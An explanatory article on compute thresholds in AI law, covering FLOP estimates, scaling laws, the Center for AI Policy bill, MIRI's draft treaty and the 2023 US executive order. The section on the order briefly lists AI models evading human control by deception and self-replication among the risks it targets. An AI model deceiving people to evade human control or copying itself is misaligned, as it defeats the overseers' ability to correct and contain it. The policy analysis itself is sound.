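# Training-compute thresholds for ranking AI systems by risk

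## What training compute is and why regulators chose it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments have used this number to pick out models for special attention. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. Other laws and proposals also use training compute, and a few set several thresholds to sort models into levels of concern. Models at the same level face the same rules because they are presumed to pose similar risk.

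A compute threshold classes an AI system as higher-risk if training it took more than a set amount of computation. The reasoning is that more computation in training makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction makes it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Each step holds only roughly, and researchers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound enough to base a law on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences, reports that some researchers favour compute thresholds if governments implement them well, others would avoid them altogether, and others would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk.

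### Counting operations

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the total operations, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips performs them. Inconsistent notation makes the two easy to confuse. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses "FLOPs" for the total work of training and "TFLOPs" for the speed of each chip, in trillions of operations per second.

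Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such rules from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give a conversion. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Run for a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same pace a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European line. Meta got there with numbers: it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 newer chips, each working at about 400 trillion operations per second, and at that rate the whole job comes to some 67 days of uninterrupted running. (The chips were working at about 41 percent of their rated speed, which is normal, and which anyone estimating a total from hardware has to allow for.)

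The distinction between FLOP and FLOP/s has legal consequences. The 2023 order had a rule for models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, however long the training took, and a separate reporting duty for owners of computing clusters above a certain capacity in FLOP/s, whatever they ran on them.

Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent figure. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the estimate is

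C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model reads a token and makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The model then has to work backwards from its error to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, so 4 more.

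Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10^25, close to Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25. This is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare each token with the others in its context. For this model, the omission comes to about 4 percent at the 8,000-token context Meta used for most of the training. Published figures for the same model can differ by similar amounts. For Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP, while DeepMind's researchers give 5.76 × 10^23. Differences of this size matter only for a model almost exactly at a threshold. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network,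 N usually stands for the parameters active on each token, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026).

There is less agreement about which operations to count than about how to calculate the total. After the first large run, called pre-training, developers put a model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. A recital of the EU AI Act includes both stages in the count, along with the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and that downstream developers do it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that post-training, despite adding little to the count, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The 1 percent figure dates from mid-2024, before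 the first reasoning models went on sale.

### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token and score it by its loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of widely varying size and found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. On their fit, loss is proportional to C^−0.05 when the developer uses the compute well, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. The regularity of this improvement impressed researchers, since some of the trends held across more than seven powers of ten. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, but they describe past experiments and are not guaranteed to continue.

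"Spends the compute well" needs explaining. Because C = 6ND, a developer on a fixed budget can double the parameters only by halving the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues thought that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla model, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods fits the loss with a formula:

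L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as parameters increase and the third as data increases, so a developer who increases only one is left with the error from the other. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. They used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. A compute threshold would not distinguish the two models, but Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, including by more than 7 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

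Their result became a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives as the compute-optimal ratio. The rule is only approximate. Meta's experiments on its own data pointed to about 41 tokens per parameter for its largest model, and it used 39. Many developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a small model takes less compute to run. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,500 per parameter. *ÜberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times Chinchilla's. A model closer to the optimal ratio could reach the same loss with less compute, so ranking by compute places overtrained models somewhat too high.

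### From prediction error to ability, and from ability to harm

The concern about a model is what it can do, and performance on specific tasks is less predictable than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as loss improved. On 18 of them (39 percent), performance rose smoothly and predictably. On the rest, it got worse, rose and then fell, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed near the floor and then jumped. Even the choice of text on which to measure loss could reverse a comparison. On one question-answering task, the better of two sets of training data became the worse one when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Their evidence comes from two existing projects, and they allow that better methods may reduce some of the irregularity.

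Others report more success in predicting task performance. Meta forecast its largest model's score on one science benchmark by first predicting the probability of the correct answer from compute, then predicting accuracy from that probability. The first step used only small models, none above 10^22 FLOP, and the forecast was slightly low. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stays the same, but a regulator has to compare rival companies, which train on different data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

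The difficulty of predicting specific abilities from compute is probably less of a problem for a threshold than for a forecast. A regulator who draws a line at 10^25 floating-point operations needs to know only that models above the line tend to be more capable overall, not how a model will score on a particular test. Sudden jumps in ability are harder to deal with, because if smaller models show no sign of the ability a law is meant to address, testing them will not reveal how much compute produces it.

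The best evidence on the overall tendency comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They related the scores of 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam above, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation across all models, and for about 45 percent among the major developers. They also put the share at the frontier at 80 to 90 percent, but that figure comes from breaking down the scores of only the single best model in an early and a late period. It shows that record scores have needed enormous compute, but it does not mean that compute would rank two leading models correctly.

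Models vary widely in how efficiently they use compute, which limits its value for ranking them. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds. Compute can separate very large models from very small ones with some confidence, but it is a poor guide to ranking models trained with similar amounts. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, also improves over time. Over the study period, advances shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. These results come from an exam, which is some guide to skill at writing malicious code, but the figures for that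 skill are unlikely to be the same.

The link between capability and harm is the weakest. Heim and Koessler write that harm also depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, how many people have the desire and means to misuse it, and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute doesn't measure how a model spreads through the economy, and that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of it. Training compute also excludes inference compute, the operations a model uses to answer a question, and more of those can improve its answers. Sara Hooker, a widely cited critic, wrote in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore shortsighted (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,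 2026). Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it correlates with loss, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, and none of these correlations is perfect.

### Heim and Koessler's case for compute

They argue that a crude proxy can still be the right place to start because better proxies are so hard to use. They base this argument on six features of training compute.

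**Training compute tracks capability and risk.** They consider this its most important and most disputed feature. Besides the chain from loss to harm, they argue that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which makes a model's failures more serious.

**Training compute is easy to measure.** It is a single number that can be calculated from a model's specifications or hardware records, and it does not become outdated as benchmarks do. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for calculating it, but they see little harm in small differences because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, however, that companies do not always disclose, or even track, the exact compute used for their models.

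**A compute threshold is hard to evade.** With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and presumably safer model. A threshold based on a particular test would be far easier to evade, because a company could train its model to do badly on that test. But a developer can also switch methods. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can produce comparable ability with much less compute.

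Developers know a model's training compute in advance, because a run that costs millions of dollars needs a plan, and the plan sets the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A law can therefore require security against theft to be in place before the model exists. Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained.

**Outsiders can check training compute.** Most developers of large models depend on data centres, whose operators can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* compares this to the control of enriched uranium, where a concentrated supply chain also makes it easier for governments to exercise control. Oversight would be harder if developers spread training over many sites.

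**Training compute tracks cost.** Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume what they call an optimistic rental price for chips and exclude staff and failed experiments. Few start-ups and hardly any university groups spend that much, so a high threshold rarely affects them. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, which would bring the cost of reaching the European threshold of 10^25 down to about $3.5 million by now.

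They also marked compute against its rivals. Part of their comparison:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of dodging | Known before development | Checkable from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
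| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

The marks are a first pass based on the authors' judgement. Compute gets only a middling mark on the most important criterion, but it scores best on nearly every criterion that makes a rule workable.

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter, a limit that supporters of thresholds sometimes leave out. Crossing the threshold should trigger notice to the government, testing and a risk assessment, perhaps with a few precautions, such as tight security, in the meantime. What the developer must do next should depend on the results, for instance on whether the model reaches capability thresholds, which are based on what a model has shown it can do. If the results are not worrying, the developer should be free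 to drop the precautions. Heim and Koessler compare this with American environmental practice, where a concentration of contaminants above a set level leads to a fuller study of the site but does not by itself determine what happens there.

There is more agreement on this point than the debate over thresholds suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny. The California report is less enthusiastic about compute and says regulators should not use it alone. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) says compute is still useful for screening models at the training stage but does not govern anything that happens afterwards.

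### Missed models and needlessly covered models

A compute threshold can miss models that fall below it but pose the risk the rule is aimed at, and it can needlessly cover models above it that don't pose that risk. Heim and Koessler call thresholds with the first flaw underinclusive and those with the second overinclusive.

Both definitions depend on the rule's purpose. The commentary *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, on the news site Transformer, accepts that compute is badly suited to problems such as non-consensual sexual imagery or racial bias. A small image generator that makes such images does real harm, but it is not a missed model under a law about large-scale attacks, because that law was never aimed at it. The same commentary grants that many large models may not pose the dangers that thresholds are meant to address, and any that don't would be needlessly covered.

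Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier, where the most capable existing models stood, at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold above that range would cover only unprecedented models and might miss a dangerous one. Setting it below the range would provide a wide margin of safety but create a lot of unnecessary paperwork. No threshold can eliminate both errors while models differ so much in efficiency. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, an efficient model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 4 × 10^26, so any threshold between those values would separate two equally capable models.

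The errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. If a model is covered needlessly, it is tested, and the developer can use the results to get out of further duties if the law allows it. This mistake costs some money and causes some delay. The rule triggers no test for a missed model, so the regulator may learn of the mistake only when someone else examines the model or when it does damage. This is a reason to set the threshold low, provided the first duties are light. If crossing the threshold immediately brings heavy obligations, needless coverage is a greater burden and the case for a higher threshold is stronger.

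Even a well-chosen threshold becomes outdated. As algorithms become more efficient, training a model with a given ability takes less compute, so a regulator who wants to keep covering such models has to lower the threshold. But the same progress, together with cheaper chips, lets smaller companies and universities train powerful models, and a lower threshold would cover these smaller developers, which the threshold was meant to exempt.

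## Scales with several levels: a US model bill and a draft treaty

A single threshold divides models into two groups and treats every model above it the same way. Some proposals instead use several levels, with heavier duties at each higher level. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published one of the more detailed examples, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It was a model bill with no sponsor in Congress at the time, and the group hoped congressional offices would borrow from it. The group's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, which the group wanted mainly because it believed private companies lack the incentive to deal fully with the risks themselves.

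### Four levels of concern

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, went through the bill section by section and quoted its main definitions. The levels work roughly like this:

| Level of concern | What puts a system there | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 FLOP, and no sign of anything that would place it higher | Register the training plan, then test every month |
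| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months of the law passing | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The bill uses compute as a proxy for risky capabilities when it separates low-concern from medium-concern systems. It defines a low-concern system as one without capabilities likely to pose major security risks, and adds that "initially" any system below 10^24 FLOP counts as low-concern. The compute threshold can therefore change without changing the definition. A medium-concern system is one with a small chance of acquiring such a capability, perhaps because it turns out somewhat more powerful or less well controlled than its developer expected.

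The bill uses compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, as an initial filter to determine who must register, and then uses test results to determine what happens next. The developer of a medium-concern system registers who will train it, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute to be used. It then tests the system every month against a list of benchmarks. If the score on any of them reaches 80 percent, the developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the system is now of high concern. A system trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore fall under stricter rules than one trained with ten times as much.

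Under the bill, a developer who deliberately lowers a model's benchmark score commits only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in jail. Training a model after the agency has refused a permit is a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years. Mowshowitz thinks deliberate sabotage should be a felony too, and the structure of the scale supports his view, since a developer who hides a high score avoids the whole permit system.

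Each of the four permits covers one particular model or collection of hardware, and a substantial change requires a new application. A panel of three randomly chosen officials has 60 days to decide, with help from private technical evaluators. For a training permit, the panel scores how well the developer has explained the capabilities it intends, why they would be safe, and what it will do if training doesn't go as predicted. The panel also looks for a clear maximum compute budget, so at this level compute limits a particular training run and is no longer used to sort systems into levels.

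### Who can move the lines

The agency's head, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, must review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz objects that this review only checks whether thresholds are adequate. He wants the agency to ask whether they are still necessary too, so that it could remove outdated limits. His account of the agency's wider powers relies partly on a summary by Google's Gemini chatbot. According to that summary, the agency can update technical definitions, and Congress can review and reject its rules. The President can also declare an emergency for up to a year and suspend permits or halt frontier development.

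The bill exempts existing systems and offers an application form of less than two pages for certain specialised ones, without changing the level of either. Examples of the specialised systems include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Eligibility for the short form depends on what a system is for rather than what it can do. Jules Robins, one of the few people who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, pointed out that a model built for a narrow task might acquire broad abilities. To predict supply and demand very well, for example, a model would have to forecast much else about the world.

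Other critics objected to the permits themselves. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would make people get the government's permission before they act. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's director, had argued in the announcement that government must be ready to intervene quickly in an AI emergency, but that doesn't settle the constitutional question. Mowshowitz supports most of the bill's aims but worries about letting officials weigh an applicant's reputation, which could shut out newcomers or a company the administration dislikes. A rejected developer can appeal to a board and then to the courts. He thinks this is backwards too, because the appeals guard against refusing a safe model when the worst mistake is to approve a dangerous one.

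He also considers 10^24 FLOP too low for medium concern. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 frontier 10 to 100 times higher, so registration and monthly tests would have applied well beyond the leading companies. How much that matters depends on the cost of the tests, and monthly testing would burden a small developer more than filing a single notice. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the *Responsible AI Act*, which bases permits on independent private audits.

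The top level is the least finished, and the agency would still have to define it. In doing so, it would consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether its developer can prove mathematically that the system is aligned (that it reliably pursues the goals people intend), and whether the system is inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expects that no system powerful enough to reach this level could currently pass such a test, so he reads the level as a ban whose threshold the drafters did not set.

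### A treaty with a ceiling

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under its three-band scale, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, the coalition must approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are prohibited.

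These numbers are small by industry standards. A single A100 chip at full speed would reach 10^22 in about a year. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of that size costs about $7,000, and one at the ceiling costs about $700,000. Thresholds this low largely remove the protection that a high threshold gives start-ups and universities.

During an approved run, inspectors check that the developer uses only accepted training methods, possibly from a fixed list, because a new algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. The agreement also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Someone with 16 H100s could break the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations per second, about the pace of Meta's chips on Llama 3, the 16 would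 pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need nearly five years to reach the ban at 10^24. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten both times.

Before Scher and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil drafted a ceiling in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which Scher and colleagues list among the plans to prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it, calls in its subtitle for blocking human-level general AI as well. The MIRI draft mainly targets superintelligence, but it too would halt progress before AI can automate AI research.

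Al Ramiah, a group of independent researchers and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI have worked on enforcement.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine legal limits with tamper-proof caps built into chips and a registry of chip owners. It mentions 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling, as an example of the initial ceilings that regulatory proposals cite.

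### Five models on the two scales

The table below lists five models by their published or estimated training compute. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model from a Chinese company, and gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimated the compute for both. The last column shows how their agreement would treat a new training run of the same size, since people could keep using existing models under the agreement.

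| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Center for AI Policy bill, by compute alone | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | About 5.8 × 10^23 | Low | Approval and monitoring |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | At least medium | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | At least medium | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10^24 | At least medium | Prohibited |
| Llama 3, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 | At least medium | Prohibited |

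Both scales sensibly put Gopher, from 2021, below the rest. The order among the other four is harder to defend. Llama 3 ranks highest, with more than nine times the compute of DeepSeek-R1, yet Scher and colleagues chose R1 and gpt-oss-120B as examples of near-frontier models in late 2025. Both are newer than Llama 3, and newer models are more capable for the same compute. Qwen3-8B shares a level with all three, despite having only 8 billion parameters, because Alibaba trained it on far more text than is compute-optimal.

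The bill handles this better than the treaty. All four models would start at medium concern or above, and the monthly tests could move R1 up regardless of its compute. Under the treaty, the order of models above 10^24 doesn't matter because all of them are prohibited. It matters instead whether any model below that line is dangerous, and the table is not enough to determine that.

### Choices in building a scale

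Someone drafting a scale like this has to decide which compute to count before choosing any numbers. The model bill counts the final training run. On a plain reading, that leaves out the compute behind a larger model whose outputs the developer trained on. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), counts the original run and any later substantial modification. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. The choice can move a model across a threshold when a developer uses a lot of compute after the first run.

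Legislators can learn very little from a figure like 10^24 unless it is compared with models they know. MIRI's ceiling is just below the training compute of R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so in late 2025 it roughly meant that no new model could be as large as these.

Levels that are too close together will sort models badly. Given the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found, two thresholds ten times apart would often put equally capable models on different levels. MIRI's thresholds are 100 times apart, so the monitored band between them is wide enough to cover most of that variation, but the extra width doesn't help sort models close to either threshold.

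A drafter can also use a measure other than compute for the upper levels, as the bill does with capability. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 executive order, but its top level is for developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That ranks companies, and a company's riskiest model may not be its most expensive. A scale from the Future of Life Institute's *Governance Framework Figure* (2023) has no compute trigger at its second level, where early signs of dangerous capabilities are enough to require registration and safety audits. Its third level lists 10^26 FLOP beside descriptions of major harm, such as a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks.

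Duties should match the quality of the evidence. Refusing permission to train or release a model should require more than a compute figure, and under the bill it does. Exceptions are harder to get right, as the bill's short form for specialised systems shows. MIRI's draft treaty also allows self-driving cars and other narrow applications, but inspectors continue to monitor the chips, so it relies less on what the developer says the system is for.

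The scale's thresholds will also need revising as developers learn to do more with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They reject tests as the main trigger for a pause because a test can only find dangers that someone thought to look for. However, they consider tests good enough for recalibrating the ceiling, with a large safety margin.

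MIRI's draft also lets the coalition change its thresholds, and it tries to delay the need for changes by restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could do it without approval. The ceiling also weakens before the agreement exists, since a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would be equivalent to one of about 3 × 10^24 in late 2025, not far short of R1.

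### Why a ban needs a lower line

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that they would generally set lower thresholds than existing laws and other prominent proposals. This seems odd at first, since heavier duties are normally a reason for a higher threshold, and a ban is the heaviest duty.

The argument for a lower threshold is that missing a model does more harm under a ban than under a reporting rule. Officials who learn that a reporting rule missed a model can still order tests, but a ban is meant to stop a certain kind of model from ever being built, and one miss can defeat it. Scher and colleagues stress that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, so they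 set the threshold well below any plausible amount.

Because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute, a ban may need a much lower threshold than a reporting rule. If a government fears what an inefficient developer could build with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a reporting rule at that number would still catch many of the models of interest. A ban would have to start at about 10^24 FLOP, because otherwise the most efficient developers could build what it is meant to prevent and stay under the threshold.

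A ban also needs a threshold that outsiders can check. Under a reporting rule, a developer can carry on while it argues with the government over a borderline case. Under the treaty, China and the United States must each believe that the other has stopped, and each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors can check compute more easily than capability, but compute is a weaker guide to danger, so the drafters set a low ceiling to compensate.

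The ban would prevent people from training many harmless models. It makes sense if pL is greater than B, where p is the chance that lifting the ban leads to a catastrophe, L is the loss from that catastrophe, and B is the benefit people give up under the ban. Scher and colleagues treat L as human extinction, so even a small p is enough to justify the ban, and they argue that a 10 percent chance is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey asked about the future of AI as a whole, not about models trained with 10^24 FLOP, so it supports caution in general much better than it supports this particular ceiling.

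### Objections to the MIRI draft

Many people who accept some risk of catastrophe would prefer to pause later, when the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that delay lets chips spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. Uncertainty about timing is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that a pause should start now. The second point is stronger, because the number of untracked chips affects whether a later pause could work at all.

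The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part to accept, and the drafters say they dislike them too. They argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let it keep improving through the other. They want the rules to be narrow and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to help with enforcement. But work that makes training more efficient also helps people build the small, specialised systems that the agreement is supposed to permit, and inspectors would have to tell the two kinds of work apart.

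Scher and colleagues answer the objection that all this monitoring would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the present course is worse, because a successful superintelligence project could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They cite nuclear inspections and export controls as precedents and suggest shared international control as a safeguard. The comparison is convincing only to readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive without an agreement. Other readers would see the new powers as a certain harm accepted to avoid a speculative one.

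Others think the draft is too weak. It leaves the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement. They also concede that the plan depends on AI continuing to need large amounts of training compute. They saw OpenAI's o-series models, which do better when they use more computation to answer a question, as an early sign that this may be changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but are less sure it would work after a delay.

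## The 2023 US executive order and the 10^26 line

Neither the model bill nor the treaty has become law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the first compute threshold in operation was the one in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order lasted less than 15 months, but its main figure of 10^26 operations now appears elsewhere, including in South Korean law.

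### What developers had to report

The order targeted what it called dual-use foundation models. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, are useful across many contexts, and perform strongly on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model that someone could easily modify to do these things also counts. Models meet the definition even if they have safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

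This is mostly a definition by capability, and nobody knew how to apply it. As Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, reported for TIME magazine, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a military-affairs think tank, said that experts could not yet tell which models were dangerous enough to qualify. The order left that problem to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to write technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, the Secretary had to use a set of interim numbers:

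| What the order covered | Interim threshold | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| A computing cluster | A capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, built or possessed it |
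| A foreign customer's training run on a US cloud service | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster like the one above | The cloud provider, under rules Commerce was to propose |

The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Chips can do some AI arithmetic in whole numbers, so a rule that counted only floating-point operations would have given developers a reason to switch to integer arithmetic.

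A developer above the model threshold, or planning to cross it, had to keep the government informed about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the trained parameters), and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to disclose only the tests they had already run on matters such as biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

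These provisions did not require companies to get the government's permission to train or release a model. The administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the reports. CIO Dive, a business technology news site, noted that the order set no consequences for companies that ignored it. The reporting duty was therefore about as light as Heim and Koessler recommend for an initial filter, though the order had no second stage where bad test results would lead to stricter rules.

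### The cluster threshold

A cluster at the reporting threshold could perform 10^20 operations per second. To reach 10^26 it would have to run for

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. At 40 percent of full speed, about what Meta's chips managed on Llama 3, the job takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together, since a reportable cluster is roughly one that could produce a reportable model in a month.

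In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works out what 10^26 means in hardware and money. He puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 2,000 trillion operations per second in a low-precision, 8-bit format. At that speed, a reportable cluster needs 50,000 H100s. Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3, about a third of that number. At the pace they kept up for Llama 3, those chips could still reach 10^26 in about six months, so a developer could train a model that was reportable under the model threshold on a cluster that nobody had to report. Cluster reports let officials know where someone could carry out a very large run quickly, whether or not anyone had announced one.

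The order's definition of a cluster did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about half as fast in the 16-bit format that many developers use as it is in 8-bit. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would exceed the threshold at the 8-bit speed but not at the 16-bit speed, although "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster figure. The restriction to one data centre was a bigger gap. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, points to methods such as Google's DiPaCo that spread training over separate sites. Two centres with 8 × 10^19 operations per second each would have gone unreported, even if they worked on the same model. Harned overstates the effect when he writes that the 10^26 model threshold applied only to training on a single reportable cluster. That condition was part of the rule for foreign cloud customers, and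 a domestic developer who split a run between sites still had to report the model.

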